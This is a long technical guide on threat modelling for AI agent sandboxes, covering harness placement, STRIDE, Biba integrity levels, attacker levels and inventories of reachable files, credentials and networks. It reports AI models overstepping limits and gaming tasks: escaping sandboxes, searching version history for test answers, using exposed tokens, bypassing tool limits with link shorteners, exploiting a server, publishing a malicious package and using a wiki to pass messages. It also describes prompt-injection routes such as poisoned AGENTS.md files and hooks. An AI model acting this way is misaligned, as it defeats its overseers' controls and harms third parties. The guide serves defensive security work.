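# Threat modelling before choosing isolation for AI agent sandboxes

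## What an agent sandbox is and what a threat model says

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command shell or a file editor, in repeated steps. Much of its work consists of writing a script, running it, reading the result and writing another, often without anyone reviewing the code before it runs. Developers therefore confine it to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and machines the code can access. Sandboxes range from a few operating-system rules on a laptop to a separate virtual machine for every session, and the stronger kinds tend to be slower and need more upkeep. A threat model helps a team decide how much slowdown and upkeep to accept. It is a written statement of what the team wants to protect, from whom, through which routes, and what it has decided to leave out.

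### One tool call from start to finish

A language model produces text and cannot run anything. A separate program, the harness, calls the model and carries out any tool calls in its output. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, describes this as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what arguments they take, and the model picks which to call and when.

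*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a single tool call. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness sends the model this request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The model replies with a structured request to run the `shell` tool, giving a working directory and the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command in the sandbox, appends the model's request and the command's output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The next reply may be another tool call, and one turn can include hundreds of them. The loop stops when the model replies with an ordinary message for the user.

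After that call, the text of the README is part of the prompt, and the agent's next command may depend on what the file's author wrote. Security people call it indirect prompt injection when someone other than the user hides hostile instructions in content an agent reads.

The sandbox also doesn't cover every tool an agent can use. In Codex it applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Bolin points out that tools the user adds through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to outside services, have to enforce their own limits. Docker runs each agent sandbox in its own small virtual machine, but MCP servers on the user's computer run outside that machine, and Docker advises treating them as trusted. When a Claude model uses Anthropic's web search, the search runs on Anthropic's servers, outside the developer's sandbox.

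### What happens underneath

When the harness runs `cat README.md`, the operating system starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory. The process cannot read the disk directly, so it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and has full control of the machine. It checks permissions and fetches the data. Processes also use system calls to open network connections and start other programs. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and the network, but the processes still use the kernel of the machine they run on. A virtual machine has its own kernel. The machine it runs on is called the host, and the system inside it is called the guest.

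Three more terms help describe how much protection such an arrangement gives. A trust boundary separates two sides, one of which must not be able to control the other at will. The attack surface is every interface through which code on one side can act on the other. For a container, this includes every system call the host kernel will accept from it, plus any shared folder and any open network route. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. For an ordinary container, this includes the whole host kernel, so a single kernel flaw may let code escape.

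Lightweight isolation relies on software alone: operating-system policies, containers, language runtimes, and user-space kernels such as gVisor. gVisor is an ordinary program that handles the sandboxed code's system calls in place of the host kernel. Hardware-backed isolation relies on the processor's virtualization features or on a separate physical machine.

### Where the harness runs

The harness can run outside the sandbox and send commands in, or run inside it with the code it launches. This choice determines which components are on the untrusted side of the trust boundary when something fails.

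The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, designed Inspect, its open-source evaluation framework, so that the harness runs outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives control as the reason, since every command comes from outside and nothing starts in the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. Inspect itself is still exposed because the harness has to read whatever the sandbox sends back. AISI expects that agents may one day use that channel to attack Inspect's Python code.

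People who write tools can create a more ordinary exposure. AISI's *Sandboxing* gives the example of a tool called `list_files` that takes a directory name and calls `sandbox().exec(["ls", dir])`. The `ls` command runs in the container, but the Python around it runs outside, in the evaluation process. If a programmer used Python's own directory-listing function instead, the tool would list the host's files, and no container setting would prevent it. Similarly, setting `network_mode: none` cuts off the container's network access but leaves the evaluation process online. Shared folders can also expose the host. Inspect by default blocks any mount that lets the sandbox write to the host, because an agent with even one writable directory might alter the configuration of later runs.

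Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the first version of the company's hosted agent service kept the harness, the session log and the sandbox in one container. This allowed direct file edits and left no interfaces to design, but it also put generated code next to the credentials. To get them, an attacker needed only to persuade the model to read its own environment. Narrowing the credentials' permissions would have helped, but the engineers did not want to rely on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. They moved the harness out of the container and made the tokens unreachable from the sandbox. The harness now calls the container like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving a string. The move also cut the median delay before the first output by roughly 60%, because a session no longer waits for a container it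 may never use.

OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* makes the same division, assigning approvals, billing and audit logs to the harness, and files and commands to the sandbox. It describes running the harness inside the sandbox as convenient for prototypes.

There is, however, an argument for running the agent loop inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why the first version of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, ran the whole loop inside a virtual machine. No process outside had the authority to exempt a command from the sandbox, so neither an injected instruction nor a tired user clicking "allow" could obtain an exemption. Anthropic later moved the loop out because the entire product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and the move seemed to weaken security only slightly, since generated code still ran inside. On this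 evidence, an outside harness is the better default, provided it cannot run the model's commands unconfined.

AISI's *Agent Bridge* is a mixed arrangement. It runs command-line agents such as Claude Code, with their harnesses, inside an Inspect sandbox, while a small proxy relays their model calls to Inspect outside. The relay is a gap in the boundary because a request passing through it can specify a web search tool that runs at the model provider. This would give the agent network access regardless of the sandbox's rules on egress (traffic leaving the sandbox). AISI therefore withholds such tools unless the evaluation allows them.

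### Shostack's four questions

Each of these designs addresses some concern, and threat modelling means writing that concern down before choosing a design. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines it as analysing representations of a system to identify security and privacy concerns. A whiteboard sketch of the harness, sandbox, tools and network is a good enough representation to start with.

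Adam Shostack, a security consultant who led the design of a version of Microsoft's threat modelling tool, reduced the practice to four questions. According to Shostack, the industry's consensus methods rest on them:

- What are we working on? Here that means the agent, its harness, its sandbox and its tools.
- What can go wrong? A deleted folder counts, and so does a leaked password.
- What are we going to do about it? The choice of isolation belongs under this question.
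- Did we do a good job? Testing the finished sandbox is part of the answer.

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the wording of the four questions. The first asks what the team is "working on" rather than "building" because "building" would include work finished long ago, which is expensive to change. Asking "What can go wrong?" avoids a debate about what counts as a threat. "Do about it" is broader than "fix" because a team may mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. For an agent, a stronger sandbox is a mitigation, whereas taking away a credential the task never needed eliminates the risk of losing it. The last question began as a check on paperwork, such as whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found any threats. It grew to include whether anyone fixed the problems and whether the team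 would do the exercise again.

Many teams use a checklist to answer the second question. The best known is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (altering data or code), repudiation (denying an action when no record can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service (using up a resource so others cannot have it) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers the system did not grant).

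STRIDE works best when an analyst can trace data through a program and check each step against its six threat categories. An invoice parser's code determines what it does with an invoice, but an agent with a shell gives the analyst much less to trace. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* contrasts software that follows predetermined paths with agents that generate their actions as they go, influenced by what they read. AISI adds that evaluators can hardly predict which tools a model will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue its own goals.

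The six categories also describe effects, whereas Anthropic's account of its products sorts risks by cause: misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, and attack from outside. Misbehaviour by the model fits STRIDE badly because there may be no adversary. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Reading a history that is already in the folder is not elevation of privilege. An outside researcher reported that files from a Cowork user's workspace could reach an outsider's account through Anthropic's own service, which the product must contact to function, even though the isolation held. This counts as information disclosure under STRIDE, but an analyst can apply that label only after thinking of the route.

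STRIDE can still be useful, but everything the sandbox permits is a better starting point for listing what can go wrong than the agent's intended behaviour. This assumes that the agent may eventually do anything the sandbox allows.

### Why the threat model comes first

Suppose someone runs an agent on her laptop to summarise a folder of her own files. The main dangers are that a mistaken command deletes the files, or that a hidden instruction in a downloaded report makes the agent send them to somebody. The agent has to read the files to do its job, so they must be available inside the sandbox, where a virtual machine protects them no better than a few operating-system rules would. Giving the agent read-only access and blocking its network connection protects the files far better.

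Suppose a company then offers the same agent, with the same model and code, to anyone who opens an account. Strangers now choose the documents the agent reads, and can use them to influence the commands it runs. Different customers' work may run on the same machines. One customer's code could then reach another customer's documents or the company's own systems. If those customers share a kernel, that kernel is most of what prevents this. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* therefore recommends separate environments for users who must not share data.

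In Anthropic's products, the strength of isolation depends on more than the number of users. The public chat service claude.ai runs code in gVisor containers, on isolated infrastructure and with a fresh filesystem for each session. Claude Code and Cowork each serve one person, but Claude Code, which runs on a developer's own computer, uses operating-system rules, while Cowork uses a full virtual machine. Anthropic reasoned that a developer can judge a shell command when the product asks for approval, and that an office worker should not have to. A team that had not written down this assumption about its users could easily have copied the wrong product.

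The form below includes a field for such assumptions. The suppliers and reach fields cover Shostack's first question, and the breaches and consequences fields cover the second. The team records what it is relying on under assumptions and the risks it accepts under exclusions. The form has no field for the type of isolation, because the team derives that from the other entries. It includes a review date because the Threat Modeling Manifesto values continuous refinement over a single delivery, and because a new tool or a more capable model can make an old answer wrong.

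| Field | What to write | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Everyone who can write code, instructions or data that the agent runs or reads | |
| Reach | Every file, credential, network address, tool and machine the code can touch | |
| Breaches | The events that count as failure, including those in which the code never leaves the sandbox | |
| Consequences | The worst result of each breach, and who bears it | |
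| Assumptions | What must stay true for the entries above to hold | |
| Exclusions | Threats the team has decided not to defend against, and why | |
| Review date | A date, and the changes that would bring it forward | |

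## Write down who supplies the code and the input

The first field of the form lists who supplies the code and the input. This entry might be two lines long for an invoice parser, but it needs to be longer for an agent because an agent acts on text from many authors and runs code that other people wrote.

### Six kinds of supplier

| Supplier | What they control | What they may want |
|---|---|---|
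| Operator, who deploys the agent | The harness, the tools, the sandbox settings and the standing instructions | A working product; the main danger is a mistake |
| User | The request, any attached files, and the answers to approval prompts | Help with a task, and sometimes access beyond their own permissions |
| Authors of web pages, files, repositories and tool responses | Text that enters the prompt, and scripts the agent may run | Usually nothing from the agent; an attacker wants data or credentials |
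| Authors of installed packages | Code that runs with the agent's permissions | Usually wide use; an attacker wants data or credentials |
| Other tenants | Their own code on the same machines | Usually their own work; an attacker wants the neighbours' data |
| The model | Every command and script it generates | No motive is needed; what matters is how it tends to behave |

A team should replace these general descriptions with particular ones, such as "anyone who can email the support inbox".

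*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) lists five sources of trouble for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. An adversary may plant text in something the agent reads, or control a tool server, and through either may influence the code the agent writes. A user with few permissions may try to use the agent's broader ones. The model may also make a harmful mistake with no adversary present. Tool servers are easy to overlook, but whoever runs one can change its tool descriptions or responses at any time, so a team that inspected a server may know little about it a few months later.

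NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists other places where attackers can hide instructions, including pull requests, version histories, and files such as `AGENTS.md` and `.cursorrules`. Agents treat these files as standing guidance, so they are more likely to follow instructions a stranger adds there than instructions in an ordinary document.

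"User" may also cover more people than the operator intended. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which Shapira and colleagues attacked agents in a live laboratory. The agents ran file commands for people other than their owners and disclosed 124 email records to someone with no right to see them. If an agent answers messages in a shared chat channel, everyone in the channel belongs in the entry.

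Operators are on the list because they make mistakes. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left an evaluation environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Some of the models then attacked real companies. The operators had supplied both the false description and the network route, without any hostile input from outsiders.

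### Who wrote the code and who influenced it

Who supplies the code and who supplies the input are separate questions, and the threat model needs an answer to both. Suppose an agent reads a web page about resizing images and then writes a script to resize some. The model wrote the script, but the page's author and the user both influenced it. If the agent instead installs an image package, the package's author wrote the code, and nobody had to influence what the model writes.

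A model handles both instructions and data as tokens, or fragments of text, and an analyst can't reliably tell which sentence in a prompt produced a given line of code. Podala Narasimha therefore writes that "we grant the attacker the agent", assuming that once an injection succeeds, the adversary controls every later choice of tool and argument.

A working rule is therefore to trust generated code no more than the least trusted input the model had read when it wrote the code.

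The rule adapts the low-water-mark policy that Kenneth Biba, then at the MITRE Corporation, set out in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Biba gave every running program and every file an integrity level, which expresses how far others may rely on it. When a program *s* reads a file *o*, the program's level *i(s)* becomes the lower of the two:

*i(s)* ← min(*i(s)*, *i(o)*)

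When a program reads a file at a lower level than its own, it drops to that file's level and may then write only to files at or below that level. For example, a program that starts at level 3 and reads a level 1 file drops to level 1 and can no longer alter a level 2 file. This prevents bad data from reaching higher-level files through a program that was trustworthy when it started.

For an agent, the session takes the place of the program. Its level is the lowest level among the user's request, the operator's instructions, and every file, page and tool response in the prompt. A model's summary of an untrusted page has the same level as the page, since the page's author may have influenced the summary. Podala Narasimha warns that an injection can persist in notes an agent saves for later sessions, so each note should carry the level of the session it came from.

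A practical drawback of Biba's policy is that an agent's level can only fall. If an agent browses the web before starting work, everything it writes afterwards is at the web's level. The usual remedy is to split the job, so that one session reads the untrusted material and a fresh session, which never sees it, does the sensitive part. The split achieves nothing if the first session passes a summary to the second.

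#### A stranger's pull request

The maintainer of an open-source project might ask a coding agent to check a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code. At first, the prompt contains her request, the operator's instructions and some project files that she and her colleagues have reviewed. A script the agent writes at this point deserves about as much trust as she does, apart from the risk of the model's own errors.

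The agent then fetches the pull request. Its title, description, commit messages and changed code all come from the stranger, so the session drops to the stranger's trust level. If the agent writes a ten-line script to reproduce a bug, the team should choose a sandbox for it as though the stranger had written it.

Next the agent runs the project's tests. The pull request may have changed them, and then the stranger wrote the code being run and needs no injection. It may also have added a package whose author is unknown to both the maintainer and the stranger. Any file these programs could write to now also belongs at the stranger's trust level.

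Biba's restriction on writing matters at the end of the job. The agent should not be able to push to the main branch, edit its own configuration or leave notes that a more trusted session will read. NVIDIA's security team wants to block all writes to agent configuration files, even those the user approves inside the tool. It gives the example of a hook, a command that runs automatically on some event. A poisoned hook can affect everyone who clones the repository. A maintainer can raise the integrity level of a change by reviewing it herself, provided she actually reads it.

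The session can also be at the stranger's level before she has typed anything. This happens if the agent opens a folder that already contains the stranger's version of `AGENTS.md` and the harness loads that file at startup.

### Five attacker levels

The team can identify whom to worry about by how much it trusts each input. It also needs to know how capable an attack to prepare for. The scale below grades capability by what the attacker does, and an attacker at one level can also use the methods of the levels below.

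| Level | What happens | What it would take to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 0: accident | Nobody is attacking; a mistaken command or a runaway loop does the damage | Limits on what a mistake can affect |
| 1: permitted means | Code uses whatever the configuration allows, such as a readable token or an open network route | Correct and narrow settings |
| 2: published vulnerabilities | Code exploits a flaw that is already public and that the operator has not patched | Prompt patching |
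| 3: new vulnerabilities | Code exploits a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about | A boundary with few flaws to find, or a second boundary behind it |
| 4: persistent and shared | Someone or something keeps looking for new flaws over many runs, and each run can use what earlier ones found | All of the above, plus detection and separation between runs |

A level 1 attack requires no skill in breaking software, and a stronger boundary does not prevent it, as with the files on the laptop. Patching protects the team at level 2 but not at level 3, where no fix has been written yet.

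The upper levels are close to the threshold OpenAI already uses to class a model's cyber capability as Critical. A model meets that threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit new flaws of all severities in many hardened real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

#### Budget, retries and parallel runs

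The same attacker can belong at different levels depending on how much computing they can buy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, by plotting the number of steps a model completes against the number of tokens it uses, up to 100 million. On a range with 32 steps, Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A team that had watched only one failed attempt might well have concluded that the model couldn't finish the range.

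Retries turn a modest success rate into a high one. If a single run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.3, three runs give about 66% and ten give about 97%. Running them in parallel gives the same odds sooner, perhaps before anyone has reacted to the first alert.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Twenty copies of a model may all get stuck at the same place, in which case the formula overstates the risk. But if one run can leave a discovery where others will read it, such as in a shared cache or a memory file, the odds of success rise with every attempt. This sharing separates level 4 from level 3, and the operator has some control over it. Capping tokens, limiting retries and deleting the sandbox after each session can keep a capable attacker from reaching level 4. These limits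 help much less against tenants, who can open more accounts.

### Evidence on people who write what the agent reads

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker uses hidden text to redirect an agent. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rates were 2.6% for Mythos 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark (the most robust model from another developer), and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the newer model as the company's most robust yet on the external benchmark.

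The success of an attack also depends heavily on where the agent works. VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, in which an attack failed all 200 times in a constrained coding environment. Against an agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards reduced this only to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78% by the eighth attempt, so many cases must have been much harder than average. Others were much easier, and an attacker who can try many pages will find those.

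Opus 5 did far better as a browser agent later in the year. The Decoder reported no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. That result is still statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of a little over 2%, and real attacks will come from people other than those who wrote the scenarios.

The working rule of treating the session as the stranger's still makes sense when, on these figures, the stranger succeeds only once in 500 attempts. One reason is volume. At a success rate of 0.2%, an agent service that reads 100,000 hostile pages a month can expect about 200 successes. Another is that the rule is for deciding what the sandbox must withstand when an injection works. The low rate is a good argument for using the more robust model, and it can reasonably affect how much a team spends on monitoring, but it doesn't make the boundary any stronger in those 200 cases.

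A hostile user has a further advantage over someone attacking through a web page, because the user can see the reply and try again. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports results for 15 models. Adversarial prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 2.7% of single-turn attempts and 24.7% of multi-turn attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. Only three Amazon models were more vulnerable in a single turn than over several. Cisco tested the models without the extra guardrails that products add, so the difference between the single-turn and multi-turn rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

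Users and page authors don't need to be good at finding software flaws to mount an attack. Once they control the agent, they can use anything the configuration permits, and they can paste in an attack on a published flaw. Level 2 is a sensible starting point for both when they are strangers. A colleague using an agent on shared systems may justify only level 1.

#### Packages

Once an agent installs a package, the package's author doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. Getting the package installed is harder, but a model's mistakes can help. Models sometimes invent plausible package names. An attacker who guesses or observes one of these names can register it and wait for another agent to make the same mistake. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) includes malware installed through such invented names among the known risks of coding agents.

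The internet-connected evaluations of 2026 accidentally showed how readily people install strangers' code. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. SecurityWeek reported that 15 third parties installed it and that the model used it to gain access to a security vendor's systems. This incident concerns Anthropic more than any other in that investigation.

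Other models may do the same. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A team that lists package authors as "volunteer developers" may therefore overlook other people's agents. Packages from unknown authors belong at least at level 2. Installing only from a reviewed list changes who supplies the code, which helps more than running the same unknown code in a stronger sandbox.

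#### Other tenants

Tenants are in a stronger position than attackers who can only act through what the model reads, because tenants run code they choose and can try again as often as their accounts allow. They can also use their own AI. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* cited estimates from UK AISI and the security firm Irregular that GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, had cyber skills between those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Those models had come out four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the previous trend, so their level of skill may take longer to spread.

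For a service open to strangers, level 3 is the right starting level for tenants. The level rises to 4 if the service is valuable enough for someone to keep attacking it, or if an attacker can cheaply open many accounts. A single-user laptop has no other tenants, and you can record that in the entry.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Measuring a model as a supplier means measuring both its capability, which is what it achieves when somebody directs it at a target, and its tendency, which is how often it does such things when nobody asked. The two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI distinguished them after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting to cheat on a test. It considered the models' ability to do this predictable but found it alarming that they did it.

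The leading models are now highly capable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones in Irregular's evaluation of whether models can find new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top category. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could each consistently take over an entire simulated company network in UK AISI's tests, in attacks that UK AISI estimated would take human experts several working days. These networks are easier to attack than a well-defended company's because they have no active defenders or defensive tooling.

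A model's tendency to break out of a sandbox can fall even as its ability to find flaws improves. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Over the same period, the models got better at finding flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1.

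The drop from 39% to 3.1% over three versions of the same line of models is encouraging, but 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is still about 56. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 covers behaviour outside such purpose-built tests, on live websites during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the cases, which fall at several levels of the scale.

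Some unwanted agent actions look like accidents. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. While working through example tasks on randomly chosen pages, it also sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The instructions for those tasks ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

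Other cases are level 1. A local government's map sends every browser a settings file containing working access tokens. Mythos 5 took these tokens and used them to query data that the government charges for. Several models used free link shorteners to get around a length limit that Anthropic had set in its own web tools to block unwanted actions, including injection attacks.

In a case that went further, Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used it to run commands there and finish its calculation. This is level 3 by the definitions above because the model found the flaw itself, although the flaw was basic and far simpler than a new vulnerability in a virtual machine.

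Anthropic attributes most of this to persistence, meaning the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that a likely cause is that some training environments had rewarded models for working around tool restrictions. Anthropic is repairing or removing those environments. It judged the real-world impact minimal and knows of no case that involved customer data.

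A related review also points towards level 1. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search for escapes in transcripts of the company's internal evaluations. In evaluations that ran inside its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used. Similarly, UK AISI reported in August 2026 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions over network access that researchers had deliberately enabled. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* notes that the model did not escape its sandbox.

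### Does good behaviour earn a lower level?

Suppose a team uses a model with an excellent record and gives it only input the team trusts. Can the team place the model at level 0, or must it use the level that matches the model's capability?

Podala Narasimha and Prasakis both plan for a hostile agent, whatever its record. Podala Narasimha's first design principle is that "the model is not a security boundary", so every control has to hold even when an adversary fully controls the agent. Training and filters make misbehaviour less likely but don't guarantee it won't happen, and attackers can search for the cases where they fail. Prasakis treats the agent itself as the adversary and calls the reason for its hostility immaterial. An injected instruction and a bad guess by the model can produce the same command, which the sandbox has to handle either way.

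Many developers act on the opposite view. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of people who use coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents largely through his own contacts, so the percentage is only a rough indication. Still, these developers have a reasonable argument. If capability alone sets the level, every task that uses a leading model belongs near the top of the scale, whether the agent is renaming holiday photographs or running strangers' code. The level then doesn't help a team decide where stronger isolation is worthwhile. The tendencies are also weak in ordinary use. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that it did so to finish the user's task.

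The disagreement is largely about what a model's good record shows. That record covers sessions in which nobody hostile is steering the model. Once an agent has read a stranger's text, the stranger may be directing whatever capability the model has, so the model's usual tendencies are a weaker guide and the capability view is right. The provider's filters may lower the threat level somewhat by blocking requests such as writing exploits, but the stranger can supply a finished exploit and ask the agent to run it.

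For sessions that read only trusted material, level 0 is too low for today's models. In the October cases, some well-trained models used tokens and loopholes that nobody had pointed out to them. Level 1 fits this evidence much better. It requires settings that would be acceptable even if the code used everything they permit, which most teams can manage.

If a single escape would do catastrophic, irreversible harm, a team should assign the model a level based on its capability, even when every input is trusted. Unprompted behaviour at level 3 is rare but has happened. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 cannot yet run cyber operations entirely alone with "novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence", which is close to a description of level 4.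 A team in this position should not rely on that judgement. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asks what test result would have changed the company's mind.

For the pull request, the completed entry might read:

- **Maintainer:** the request and any approvals. Level 0.
- **Contributor, who may be anyone with an account:** the changed code, the tests, the description and the commit messages. Level 2, or level 3 if the sandbox can reach the keys that sign releases.
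- **Authors of packages the change adds:** code that runs during installation and testing. Level 2, or level 3 under the same condition.
- **Model, with its exact version:** all generated commands. Level 1 until the agent opens the pull request, and from then on the contributor's level or the model's capability, whichever is higher.
- **Other tenants:** none if the agent runs on the maintainer's own machine; level 3 if it runs on a shared service.

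## List everything the code can reach

The second field of the form is reach. Teams tend to copy this entry from the sandbox's settings, which leaves gaps. For example, a container with no internet access may still be able to send requests to a server that has it. It is safer to list what the code can reach directly and then work out what it could reach through each item.

### Taking the inventory

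It helps to open a shell inside the sandbox, with the agent's own account and settings, because configuration files record only what somebody intended.

#### Files and credentials

The list should start with files and record read and write access separately. The agent usually needs both in its workspace, the project folder. Trouble tends to come from other folders. Some sandboxes expose files from the developer's home directory to reproduce her usual environment, and NVIDIA warns that unrestricted reading there lets an attacker explore the machine and find secrets. Its red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, would ideally allow these reads only while the sandbox is starting.

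Anything earlier sessions left behind belongs on the list. A sandbox that runs for weeks collects downloaded packages, cached logins and code from other projects. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI regained administrator access to an internal service using key material that earlier agents had left in a readable cache.

Each credential needs its own line stating what it gives access to and when it expires. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team found tokens in code repositories, `.env` files, shell histories and `.netrc` files during six months of attacks on working agents. Command-line tools often cause this because they save logins in predictable places and readily print them.

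The team also found secrets in environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers have long put secrets there to keep them off the disk. That is reasonable when only their own code runs in the container, but an agent with a shell can print every variable with one command.

Cloud machines have one more source of credentials, the metadata service. This is an internal address that can issue temporary credentials to programs running on the machine. It's easy to miss because the credentials don't appear in any file or variable until a program asks for them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, documents the sandboxes in its evaluation system, Hawk, in *Isolation Levels*. Hawk keeps mounted secrets and cluster login tokens out of its sandboxes, and its policy for one type of microVM also denies access to metadata.

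#### Network destinations, shared services and other sandboxes

For each network destination, the list should include the port and whether the code can send data there or only fetch it. Sending and fetching are hard to separate. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes agents whose environment was supposed to let them read the web but not write to it. The agents found they could edit a small programming wiki and used it as a message board.

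Hawk's strict level starts with no internet access. An evaluator adds hosts by exact name, and the code can reach them only on the two standard web ports. The DNS resolver, the server that turns names into addresses, also belongs on the list of what the code can reach, because a lookup can carry data out.

The next items to list are shared services such as package mirrors, caches, databases and log collectors. A package mirror is an internal server that supplies software packages so that sandboxes don't have to contact public repositories. For each service, the list should record who else uses it, what it can connect to, whether the code can store anything on it, and which login the code uses.

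The list also includes any other sandboxes the code can affect, directly or through a shared folder or service. Hawk's sandboxes share machines, but METR keeps them from reaching one another's evaluations or the cluster's management interface, even when an evaluator gives a sandbox full internet access.

#### The kernel, the harness and the provider's tools

The host kernel goes on the list if the sandbox is an ordinary container or uses macOS Seatbelt, Windows AppContainer or Linux's Bubblewrap, because all of these share it. None of Hawk's hardened runtimes can pass through a GPU, so if an evaluator allows one, that part of the task runs in an ordinary container, where the agent's remaining administrator powers act on the host kernel. To compensate, METR suggests cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approvals or using dedicated machines.

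The harness belongs on the list because it reads the sandbox's output. If the agent's commands run under the harness's own account, they can also reach everything the harness holds. Inspect has an option to run commands this way, without a container. Hawk blocks that option at every isolation level, with no exemptions.

The list should also include web search and other tools that run on the model provider's servers. METR treats enabling one of these tools as granting network access. Hawk can reject model requests that use them, and its error message doesn't name the setting that would allow them, because the caller may be the model under test.

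#### Outputs that run somewhere else

The last part of the inventory covers files that the agent can write and another program may later execute outside the sandbox, such as shell startup files, hooks, tool-server settings and the scripts bundled with an agent's "skills". They are easy to overlook because nothing happens while the agent is running. NVIDIA advises never mounting a writable folder at a path from which something later runs code.

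This is difficult for code repositories because much of what they contain is meant to run eventually. A workable compromise is to list only the files that run automatically before anyone reads them. In the pull request example, these would include hooks in the project folder and any workflow file that a build service runs when the agent pushes a branch.

### Transitive reach

Transitive reach is what the code could get at through other systems. A diagram can show this, with a node for each system and an arrow from X to Y whenever X can send Y something that Y acts on, such as a request, a reply or a file.

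1. Write 0 beside every system that has an arrow from the sandbox.
2. Suppose an attacker takes over each of those systems. Write 1 beside every unmarked system that their arrows point to.
3. Suppose the attacker takes those over too, write 2 beside the next ones, and continue until there is nothing new to mark.

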